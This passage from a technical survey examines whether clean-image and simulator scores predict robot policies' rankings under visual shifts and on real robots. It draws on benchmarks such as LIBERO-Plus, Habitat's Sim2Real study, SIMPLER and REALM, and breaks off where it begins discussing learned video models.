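New colours and backgrounds normally keep all the information the task needs, so a single policy can be optimal before and after the change, as Irpan and Song's principle requires. Other changes remove some of that information, for example when something covers the lens. Even the best possible policy may then fail, so a low score is partly due to the test and not only to the policy.

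A camera shift can belong to either group, depending on whether the objects stay in the picture. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, checked this for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They replayed a human demonstration under every altered camera and recorded which relevant objects were visible in each frame. In 5% of the camera episodes, an object the robot needed never appeared. But the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% on one group of tasks after a large camera move that hid nothing, so that failure came from the policy itself.

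Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which may still supply what the fixed camera has lost. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when both cameras were black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when only the fixed camera was black.

### Two early benchmarks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a plain background and constant lighting. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds random object colours, video backgrounds and changes of camera position to six of these tasks. Each distraction can range from barely noticeable to severe, and can either stay constant during an episode or change smoothly.

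They compared two learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, each on its own, with RAD and with DrQ, which are two versions of random image cropping. The table gives average returns with all three distractions present and constant within each episode.

| Method | Clean | Easy distractions | Medium distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 113 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 165 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 126 |
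| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 170 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 109 |
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 76 |

The order changed as well as the scores. The Spearman correlation between the clean and easy columns is 0.71, and a developer who chose the clean winner would lose 135 of the 317 points available under easy distractions. However, the four cropping methods scored so similarly on clean images that their order there was mostly noise. They were effectively tied until the distractions put QT-Opt ahead.

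Stone and colleagues also ran a blind agent, whose camera faced backwards, as a baseline. At medium difficulty with moving distractions, the methods being compared barely beat it, so their scores there are close to the floor and are of little use for ranking them.

The agents in the table trained with the distractions, so the table ranks how well each method learns with distractions present. In a separate experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents on clean images and added distractions only during testing. The best methods lost half their score when the colour change reached 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, when the camera change reached 0.2, or when a video made up less than a tenth of the background. In this experiment, SAC agents coped better with new colours than QT-Opt agents, so which algorithm did better depended on whether the agents had trained with the distractions.

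Hansen and Wang's DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark uses only this second design. Agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested with random colours or video backgrounds, each at two levels of difficulty. The easy video test replaces only the sky, while the hard one replaces the whole background. On the walking task, agents trained with RAD scored an average of 606 in the easy video test and 56 in the hard one.

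Hansen and Wang's method, SODA, trains the image-processing part of the network to give similar outputs for a normal image and an altered copy, but learns the actions from normal images only. It beat three earlier methods in nine of ten comparisons on altered images. During training it learned about as fast as plain SAC and reached similar returns, so performance on normal images was little indication of the difference on altered ones.

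They published clean and altered returns side by side for one further task, in which a simulated arm pushes a cube to a target:

| Method | Clean | Random colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA, image overlay | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| SAC, image overlay | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| SAC | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SODA, random convolution | 14.4 | 1.4 | −4.5 |
| SAC, domain randomisation | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
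| SAC, random convolution | 0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 |

The ranking on clean observations has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with each of the two rankings on altered observations, and the same method ranks first in all three. Domain randomisation moves from fifth to third, though training on the same colours helped it in the colour test. The middle ranks are uncertain because each method had only five runs, with standard deviations of up to 7.5.

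*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the benchmark to compare eleven methods, and *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) still uses it to test a new method.

### BridgeV2-Star, a test on a real robot

Gao and colleagues applied their taxonomy in BridgeV2-Star, a benchmark with a physical robot arm at a toy sink. It has four base tasks, such as "put carrot on plate", and 55 altered versions that cover 13 of the taxonomy's 22 axes. They trained three vision-language-action policies on the public Bridge V2 dataset, adding 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task to ensure that these tasks were familiar. They then ran each policy five times per condition, for 885 trials in all.

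The policies struggled on most axes. Purely visual changes generally did less harm than changes that required new movements, with one exception, the camera viewpoint. Adding up the individual results gives these success rates:

| | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base tasks | 14/20 | 19/20 | 18/20 |
| Extra objects or another sink colour | 19/40 | 23/40 | 27/40 |
| Another plate colour | 8/15 | 12/15 | 11/15 |
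| Another camera position | 0/20 | 3/20 | 5/20 |

OpenVLA comes last in every row, so the clean test correctly identified the weakest policy. MiniVLA and π0 swap ranks, but they differ by only one trial on the base tasks. All five of π0's successes with the moved camera came from the knife condition, where it succeeded every time. The data therefore can't establish which of the two performs better from a new viewpoint.

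A version of OpenVLA trained on a much larger dataset from many robots improved on several other axes but failed all ten trials with a moved camera.

### Lighting, covered cameras, starting poses and wording

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of simulated rooms and uses it to change one condition at a time. The policies it tests had trained on DROID, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations. Changing the brightness of the lights had little effect on how well π0.5 picked up objects, probably because its developers had varied the training images in similar ways.

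Covering a camera lowered success far more. π0.5 succeeded in 2% of trials with the wrist camera covered and in 20% with the fixed camera covered. A benchmark that covered only one camera would give quite different impressions of the policy depending on which one it covered. Starting the arm with its joints in unusual positions also lowered success, but this changes more than the images.

The instruction is part of what a policy observes, and its wording affected the comparison between two policies. π0 came within 1% of π0.5 when instructions used phrasings common in DROID, but the gap was 14% with other phrasings. Kim and colleagues infer that the weakness of π0, the older policy, is in how it processes language, not in how it moves.

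A policy can be insensitive to wording because it ignores the instruction, so insensitivity isn't always a strength. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. It also usually went for the original object when they asked for a different one in the same scene. The policy can apparently do some tasks without an instruction and still be misled by one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR* that adding an irrelevant clause reduced its success to almost nothing.

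### Is a clean score a fair guide to visual robustness?

The altered versions of LIBERO are the best test of this view because they cover more policies. Fei and colleagues ran ten policies on the original tasks and on seven kinds of altered task. The figures below use their published success rates to measure agreement for the four purely visual changes, with the clean score as the metric and the altered result as the target. MMRV and regret are in percentage points.

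| Change | Spearman | MMRV | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.87 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Background | 0.85 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.59 | 31.2 | 8.5 |
| Image noise and blur | 0.56 | 27.8 | 3.1 |

When the lighting or background changed, the policies that were weak on clean images were generally still weak. When the camera moved, most of the disagreement with the clean ranking came from one policy, π0-FAST, which was eighth of ten on clean images (85.5%) and first after the move (66.4%). Without it, the correlation between clean and moved-camera results would be 0.90. But a developer who used the clean test to draw up a short list would have discarded π0-FAST.

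Clean scores are much less useful among the policies near the top. Six of the ten scored between 94.2% and 97.6% on clean images, but between 4.3% and 59.7% when the camera was moved. UniVLA led π0 by one percentage point on clean images, but with image noise it succeeded in 25.3% of trials and π0 in 79.4%.

Part of this spread comes from differences in which cameras the policies use. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% after the viewpoint change, and a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. The benchmark moves only the fixed camera, so the first version still had a familiar view from its wrist camera.

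Cui and colleagues altered both cameras, at five levels of severity. These are success rates in percent, averaged over the levels:

| Policy | Clean | Fixed camera turned | Fixed camera moved | Wrist camera shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 82.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 88.4 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 72.3 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
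| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 57.5 | 69.5 |
| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 35.3 | 21.5 | 75.8 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 | 84.0 |
| Spearman with clean | | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

X-VLA has the best clean score but ranks seventh of eight when the fixed camera turns, so choosing it by clean score gives a regret of 54 percentage points. NORA rises from last place to second when the wrist camera shifts. According to Fei and colleagues, NORA uses only the fixed camera, so this fault can't affect it. NORA would be a good choice for a robot whose wrist camera often comes loose, but this result doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar images.

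OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on the alterations in *LIBERO-Plus*. On clean images, the two differ by 0.4 points. When the fixed camera is moved, the extra training raises the score by almost 20 points. It doesn't help when the wrist camera shifts, a change that training did not include.

A policy that is robust to one visual change can still do badly under another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that lost at most 1.6 points under new lighting, backgrounds and image noise but fell to 9.8% under new camera positions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy with a clean score of 96.75% kept 94.9% under new lighting but only 65.7% under new viewpoints.

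So evaluators can use a clean score to rule out policies that are bad at the task, and to rank policies reasonably well when only the lighting or background will change. They shouldn't use it to choose between policies that all succeed more than nine times in ten, especially if the camera might move.

### What a benchmark should report for each change

Checking a ranking requires every policy's success rate before and after each change, measured on the same tasks and starting positions. The drop alone can mislead, as the generalisation gap did. Under image noise in *LIBERO-Plus*, for example, π0-FAST's success rate fell less than π0's but ended up lower. *LIBERO-MOR* reports the share of its success rate on unaltered tasks that each policy keeps. By that measure, OpenVLA-OFT ranks just above AVA-VLA, although AVA-VLA succeeds slightly more often on the altered tasks.

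An average over many kinds of change hides reversals in the ranking, and the benchmark's designer chooses the weights. Of the 22 kinds of change in *LIBERO-MOR*, ten affect the camera images and four the instruction, and each kind counts equally. *LIBERO-Plus* has 1,599 variants with a new viewpoint and 1,076 with a new background, according to *DIVA* (2026). A developer whose robot will see new backgrounds but never a moved camera should weight these variants differently. OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera beats π0-FAST by 25 points on the background variants but loses by 50 on the viewpoint variants.

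Chen and colleagues also report results for each of three severity levels, and the order can depend on the level. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 and TBD-VLA both succeed in about 65% of trials. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA stays near 65% while π0.5 falls to about 0.5%. It is odd that TBD-VLA loses almost a third of its successes under mild blur but no more under heavier blur, and something else in the altered runs may be lowering its success. Running the same software with the blur strength set to zero would settle the question.

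The benchmark should also report whether the task was still possible after the observations changed, using a visibility check like Cui and colleagues' and a blind baseline like Stone and colleagues'. It should list the cameras each policy uses and the alterations included in its training, since both moved policies several places in the tables above.

Finally, each ranking should be reported with its uncertainty. In *LIBERO-MOR*, AVA-VLA leads CogACT on clean images by 95% to 94%, a difference of two episodes out of 200. CogACT leads on altered tasks by 58.3% to 49.7%, but this reversal mainly shows that the clean test had not separated the two policies. Cui and colleagues recomputed their rankings thousands of times with different random samples of the tasks. At the middle severity, π0.5 came first in at least 99% of the samples for three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, but in only 65%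 for the group with the longest tasks, where five other policies were statistically tied with it.

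## Does a ranking made in a simulator hold on a real robot?

Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot usually changes both what the policy observes and how the world responds to its actions. The second change is called a dynamics shift. For example, real wheels slip, motors lag behind their commands, and a bottle that stays put in a simulated gripper may slide out of a real one. Simulators are still attractive because they can rank policies before any has run on the robot, whereas off-policy classification needed thousands of real grasps.

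### Transfer and prediction

Transfer is whether a policy trained in a simulator works on the real robot, while prediction is whether the simulator ranks several policies in the same order as the robot does. A simulator can be good for one and not the other, because policies can succeed much less often on the robot and still keep their order, or keep their average success rate and change order.

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five pretrained vision models, which are networks that turn a camera image into features a policy can use. For four manipulation tasks, they trained policies on simulated demonstrations and tested them in simulation, then trained matching policies on real demonstrations and tested them on real robots. The two sets of success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.895, so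 success in simulation predicted success on real robots well. But when they ran the simulation-trained policies on the robots, success at moving an arm to a target position fell from at least 80% to zero with all five vision models. Success at picking up a bottle fell from at least 70% to zero.

Navigation transferred much better. Policies trained only in simulation had to find the place shown in a photograph, and the best one succeeded in nine of ten real episodes. Even so, a different policy had come first in simulation, by one percentage point, and it succeeded in only six of ten real episodes. Ten episodes are too few to be sure which policy is better.

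The correlation of 0.895 pools 20 results, one for each vision model on each task, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Reaching a position is easy and pushing a cube is hard, both in simulation and on the real robot. If the simulator's order of the vision models within each task had no relation to the real order, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.80. Within single tasks, the published success rates give Spearman correlations of 0.71, 0.67, 0.82 and 0.46. The simulator did help to rank the models, but less than the pooled figure suggests.

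X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. This correlation seems to measure whether the same tasks are hard for one model in both settings, so it doesn't show which of several models is best.

Silwal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.475 between their real results and those from an existing simulated benchmark that did not copy the real conditions. They conclude that a simulated test should match the real one even in details such as the number of demonstrations and the choice of training snapshot. Some of the benchmark's tasks also differed from the real ones, which could partly explain the mismatch.

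### Nine navigation agents in a scanned room

A public navigation challenge in 2019 ranked its entries entirely in Habitat, a simulator that reproduces indoor spaces from 3D scans. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether such a ranking would hold on a robot.

At each step, the agent receives a camera image and the distance and direction to its goal. It can turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 0.25 metres, or stop. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in no more than 200 steps.

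Kadian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine agents for 500 million steps each in 72 scanned buildings. Three agents used colour images, three used a depth camera, and three used depth estimated from colour images. Within each group, the agents differed in how the training simulator handled collisions and how much random error it added to their movements.

The test took place in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory that none of the agents had encountered in training. The experimenters set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and scanned each one, which took about ten minutes. In every arrangement, each agent drove five routes three times in the real room and three times in its simulated replica, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, while a set of simulated results took less than a minute.

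Besides the success rate, they used a score called SPL, which also rewards short routes:

SPL = average of S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal by a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5 for that episode.

The Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) measures how well the simulator predicted real results. It is the Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. With settings much like those of the 2019 challenge, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Nine of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality when ranked by SPL, so the challenge might have had different winners on a real robot.

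### How agents gained from sliding along walls

The low correlation came largely from a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent moved into a wall, the simulator let it slide along the surface, as many game engines do to make movement smoother for human players. The real robot has bump sensors and stops on contact.

Sliding let the agents get around an obstacle by pushing against it instead of steering past it. It also gave them credit for shorter routes than any robot could drive, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even where that line cut through the corner of a wall.

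With sliding allowed, all but one of the agents had simulated success rates close to 100%, but their real success rates varied widely. This ceiling effect explains why the correlation was so much lower for success than for SPL.

Sliding also helped some agents far more than others, which can change a ranking. Of two agents that used estimated depth, one had trained with sliding and the other without it. Their real SPL scores were 0.58 and 0.53, respectively. In the simulator with sliding on, they scored 0.80 and 0.37, a gap of 0.43 instead of 0.05. With sliding off, they scored 0.44 and 0.37.

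Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot, but in this room the three agents that had trained with sliding had a mean real SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. Those three had also trained without motor noise, so the difference can't be attributed to sliding alone. Still, sliding seems to have reduced the simulator's accuracy as a test more than it hurt the agents' performance on the robot.

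Reinforcement learning makes this kind of problem likely because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, even if it works only because of a programming shortcut. Kadian and colleagues mention agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that learned to "surf" on top of obstacles. Policies that have learned to exploit a simulator error score too well in that simulator, and longer training gives them more chances to find such errors. Policies trained only on real data have had no chance to learn these exploits, although their simulator scores can still be wrong for other reasons.

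### Settings chosen with the real results in hand

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings whose results correlated best with the real ones. They tried 11 levels of motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and kept the best combination, which had no sliding and no noise. The last three rows of the table below are calculated from each agent's published average SPL.

| | Challenge settings | Sliding off, no noise |
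|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pearson correlation, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Reversed pairs of 36, SPL | 9 | 5 |
| Spearman correlation, SPL | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MMRV, SPL | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Regret@1, SPL | 0 | 0 |

The new settings are better on every measure except regret@1, which was already zero. The agent that did best on the real robot used a depth camera and had trained with full motor noise. It ranked first by SPL in the simulator under both settings, but its lead grew from 0.01 to about 0.06 under the new ones, so choosing it depended less on luck.

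However, the experimenters chose the settings using the same nine agents and real runs that they used to report the improvement. With 22 combinations of settings and only nine agents, the best combination will partly fit the noise in those runs. The figure of 0.844 therefore shows that Habitat can reproduce these results when tuned to them, but it probably overestimates how well the tuned simulator would rank new agents.

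The real robot can't slide, so turning sliding off in the simulator makes sense regardless of the search results. Real motors are noisy, however, so the case for removing motor noise depends on the search. Kadian and colleagues suggest that zero noise came out best because their noise model was inaccurate. A fairer test would choose the settings using some of the agents and obstacle arrangements, then measure the correlation on the rest.

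They also scored the nine agents in simulated copies of furnished homes, offices and other buildings, where no real robot drove. The real ranking from the laboratory has a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the ranking in those buildings when sliding is on, but only 0.19 when it is off. With sliding off, the three agents that had trained with sliding on score near the bottom in the furnished buildings, although they coped reasonably well with a few cardboard boxes. A real robot would probably get stuck on the furniture too, so sliding should still be off. But in that case, even a real ranking from the laboratory is a poor guide to the ranking in a furnished home.

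The quality of the scan mattered as well. Deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the replica's surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues took policies trained on real robots and tested them in simulated copies of the real workspaces. These copies form a test suite called SIMPLER, which covers two real set-ups, one with a mobile robot from Google and one with a small arm called WidowX. The researchers concentrated on reproducing the robot's movements and the camera images, and did not try to copy every physical detail.

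To match the movements, they took recorded demonstrations from the real robot and replayed the same commands in the simulator. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimise

L = (1/T) Σ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + rotation error,

where xₜ is the position of the real gripper at step t, x′ₜ is the position of the simulated one, and T is the number of steps. With the real controller's own values, the simulated arm drifted off course and missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up. After the adjustment it picked up the can.

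To make its simulated images match the real ones, SIMPLER uses a photograph of the real scene, with the robot and movable objects erased, as a backdrop. It also projects photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones and recolours the simulated arm. An alternative version of SIMPLER skips these steps and averages each policy's results over scenes with many different backgrounds, lights and textures.

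Li and colleagues compared both versions with the action error on held-out demonstrations. The table shows averages over three tasks on the Google robot, with six policies.

| Score used for ranking | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER, varied scenes | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER, matched scenes | 0.924 | 0.056 |

On the WidowX arm, SIMPLER ranked all the policies correctly on every task but one.

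The tuning here is less circular than in the Habitat study because Li and colleagues fitted the joints to recorded movements, not to the policies' success rates. They also tested a prediction from the simulator on the real robot. In the simulator, the policy Octo-Base never picked up a can when the arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the recoloured arms. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. The experimenters then covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

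### Which mismatches change the order

Li and colleagues also deliberately detuned the simulator's joints for a can-picking task, which raised the error in reproducing real movements from 0.131 to 0.267 and then to 0.432. These larger movement errors made the ranking worse, raising MMRV from 0.031 to 0.070 and then to 0.100.

Errors in the objects' physics did less harm. When the experimenters varied the can's mass and the friction of the gripper and a cabinet's joints within plausible limits, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the order of the policies changed little and agreement with the real results stayed high. The tasks involved rigid objects, so the result may not extend to cloth or liquids, which are harder to simulate.

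Matching the appearance of only part of a scene could make the simulator's ranking less accurate. In a test of three policies opening or closing a drawer, MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm, and fell to 0.050 when all three matched. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistent parts of an image confuse the policies. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because with only three policies, a change in the order of one pair can produce differences this large.

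The simulator also reproduced the effect of some observation shifts. In tests with two versions of a policy called RT-1, a patterned table lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while a table in a new plain colour lowered it by 4% on the robot and 2% in simulation. This comparison helps a developer find a policy's weak points, but it doesn't test how well the simulator ranks several policies under each change.

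### Three simulators and five newer policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) made that test by comparing SIMPLER with two other simulated test suites, VLA-Arena and REALM. It used five vision-language-action policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The experimenters built nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening containers, and reproduced them on a real arm. SIMPLER covered seven of the nine. The experimenters ranked the policies separately under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to be handled. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulated ranking and the real one.

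| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

SIMPLER had no test with new objects, so its average covers three changes. On those same three changes, VLA-Arena averages 0.600 and REALM's average remains 0.700.

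VLA-Arena's average covers the widest range of results. Its ranking matched the real robot's exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. With changed appearance, VLA-Arena put π0-FAST second and GR00T N1.7 fourth, while on the real robot GR00T N1.7 came first and π0-FAST last. The changes in lighting, blur and contrast may have affected the policies differently in VLA-Arena than in reality. Unrealistic graphics alone can't easily explain the mismatch, because the policies also worked from the simulator's images in the wording test. A developer who expects new lighting should therefore look at the appearance result instead of the average.

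The simulators differed less in how often they picked the best policy than in Spearman correlation. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked π0.5 first under all four changes, and it was the best policy on the real robot under three of them. SIMPLER picked the best policy under two of three changes. Much of the difference in correlation therefore comes from lower places in the rankings. A developer who always chose π0.5 would have done as well as one who followed REALM.

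Some of these differences may be noise, because each task had only five real trials. The REALM results for layout also depend on a change to the original suite, which keeps the object to be handled in place and varies only the objects around it. The experimenters moved the object itself, because a policy could otherwise succeed by repeating a memorised movement.

### Do policies fail for the same reasons?

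A simulator might rank policies correctly but exaggerate the effect of, say, moving an object. The same comparison therefore measured which changes did the most harm. For a given policy, let S be its success rate under one change, and let S_max and S_min be its highest and lowest success rates under any of the changes. Its sensitivity to that change is

I = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of trials with a new appearance, 70% with new wording, 50% with a new layout and 40% with new objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Zero marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful. These are the averages over the five policies:

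| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | – |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 |

New objects reduced every policy's performance the most on the real robot, and REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena, a new layout reduced performance the most, and new objects had a much smaller effect. A team that used VLA-Arena to decide what to improve would probably have worked on layout changes, even though new objects were the bigger problem on the real robot.

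*A Practical Recipe* argues that simulators in which policies fail realistically also rank them better. Of the three simulators tested, REALM did best on both measures, but three are too few to establish a general relationship. The two properties are also mathematically independent. If a simulator doubles all of one policy's success rates and leaves the other policies alone, that policy's sensitivities stay the same, because the factor of two cancels out of the formula, but its place in the ranking may change. Sensitivity is therefore useful for diagnosing weaknesses, but the ranking has to be checked separately.

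### Adapting the policies to the simulator

A policy that works well on a real robot may do badly in a simulator simply because the images and physics are unfamiliar. After each policy was trained briefly on demonstrations recorded in REALM to reduce this handicap, the average Spearman correlation with the real rankings rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The mean error between the simulated and real sensitivities also fell, from 0.110 to 0.041.

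The extra training did not make every policy better at the tasks. The π policies, for instance, became worse at stacking a cube. Even then, the training can improve the ranking if it removes differences that the policies show only in the simulator.

Extra training on five demonstrations per task improved several of the measures, and ten gave the best agreement overall. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no extra training. The experimenters think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as new wording.

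As in the Habitat study, the same real results served to choose the amount of training and to measure how well it worked. With five policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.9, so a rise from 0.700 to 0.875 amounts to a few corrected places. Light adaptation looks promising, but ten demonstrations may not be the right number for another simulator or set of policies. The simulator is also then scoring an adapted copy of each policy, which may differ from the policy that will run on the robot.

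### Why SIMPLER did well in one study and poorly in the other

SIMPLER's average correlation fell from 0.924 (Pearson) in 2024 to 0.400 (Spearman) in 2026. The change of measure accounts for almost none of the drop, since SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation in the 2026 comparison was 0.402.

The choice of policies probably explains part of the fall in correlation. Three of the six policies in the 2024 table were snapshots of RT-1 from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and the end. Almost any reasonable test separates a policy that has barely started training from a finished one, so including both raises the correlation. The 2026 comparison included no partly trained policies.

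Closely matched policies can't be the whole explanation, however, because they should tend to produce a lower MMRV, and SIMPLER's average rose from 0.056 to 0.128. The simulator also misranked policies whose real performance differed by more.

The test conditions had also changed. Li and colleagues had fitted SIMPLER's scenes and joint settings to two robots. The 2026 comparison used a different arm and newly built tasks, so the earlier fitting did not carry over. The 2024 averages come from ordinary versions of the tasks, while the 2026 averages come from altered ones. SIMPLER did worst with new wording and new layouts, which its original matching procedure does not address. Noise in the real trials may have lowered the 2026 figures further.

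These explanations are hard to separate with the existing data. Running the five newer policies in SIMPLER's original WidowX scenes, and on a real WidowX arm, would show how much of the fall comes from the policies. Until then, the 0.924 figure applies to carefully fitted scenes and a varied set of policies, and a developer can't count on getting the same value for a new robot.

### Does the simulator have to copy the real room?

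*MolmoSpaces* uses thousands of generated rooms, none of which needs to match the place where the robot will work, whereas the simulators discussed so far all copied a particular workspace or task. Kim and colleagues compared its results with those of RoboArena, in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman 0.98, based on 752 real RoboArena tasks.

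An average over many varied simulated rooms can apparently rank policies as well as a close copy of one room, at least when the real tests are varied too. The peculiarities of single scenes partly cancel out in the average. The evidence is much stronger for picking up objects than for anything else. For opening and closing drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures, the correlations were positive but less certain, because fewer real trials were available. The real scores also came from existing tests, and RoboArena gave partial credit for unfinished attempts. Such an average shows which policy is generally better at picking things up, but not which will do best in one unusual kitchen.

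Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) studied that narrower question in *YUBI-Real2Sim*. They photographed three workspaces with a wide-angle camera and reconstructed each by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. For each of three tasks, they compared two policies in all three workspaces, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy.

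The simulator and real-robot rankings agreed in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was moving a cup in one of the workspaces, where the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, a difference of one trial in 20. Choosing the wrong one would lower the real success rate by at most a few percentage points. But their simulated success rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, respectively, so the simulation results didn't show that the choice was close. The nine comparisons involve only three pairs of policies, each in three places, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated pairs would be.

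The simulated success rates themselves were off by 31 percentage points on average. Part of the error may come from the simulator's simplified dynamics, in which an object attaches to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so it never slips out. Most of the rankings were still correct, but a ranking could be wrong if one policy gripped objects much less securely than the other, because the simulator would hide that weakness.

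Nishizawa and colleagues also damaged the reconstructions to see whether the choices would change. Cutting a hole in the ceiling or adding floating specks reduced the number of correct choices from eight to seven. Rebuilding the scenes from a single forward view at each camera position left the number at eight, but removing a random 30% of those views reduced it to six. Most of the changed choices came from one comparison, putting tape into a box, in which the two policies had succeeded 15 and 14 times out of 80 in the undamaged simulator. With the smaller of two ceiling holes, the counts became 1 and 9, which a developer would have read as a clear win for the wrong policy.

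The experimenters tested whether five automatic measures of image quality could warn of such cases, using the results from two workspaces to set a pass mark for the third. The best measure correctly judged whether the simulator's choice was reliable in 32 of 45 cases, fewer than the 35 that always answering "reliable" would have got right.

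## Can a learned video model replace the real test?

A video model learns from recordings how a scene changes when a robot moves, so nobody has to model the objects and their physics by hand, as physics-based simulators require. Video generators have improved greatly since 2019, when Irpan and colleagues avoided image prediction. Several teams now run policies inside these models and compare the resulting rankings with those from real tests.

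### The loop, step by step

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, start each test from real camera images of a scene and then proceed as follows:

1. The policy receives the current images, the written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It proposes a short series of movements.
3. Ordinary geometry gives the path that the gripper would take.
4. The video model generates the next frames from the earlier frames and that path.
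5. The newest frame goes back to the policy, which proposes its next movements.
6. After 30 seconds of video, a judge scores the clip.

If x₀ is the real starting image, xᵢ the i-th generated frame and aᵢ the action before it, the model's probability for a whole clip is

p(x₁, …, x_N | x₀, a₁, …, a_N) = Π p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

The video model never receives the instruction, so it can't simply draw the outcome that the instruction asks for.

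Some teams skip step 5 and play back actions recorded during a real trial. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did this for six policies in 90 matched sessions and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.002. Playback is easier than running the full loop because the recorded actions already contain the policy's reactions to what happened in the trial. If the robot dropped a cup and went back for it, the recording includes the movement back. A policy that has never run on the robot has no such recording, so only the full loop can replace its first real test.

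### Where errors enter

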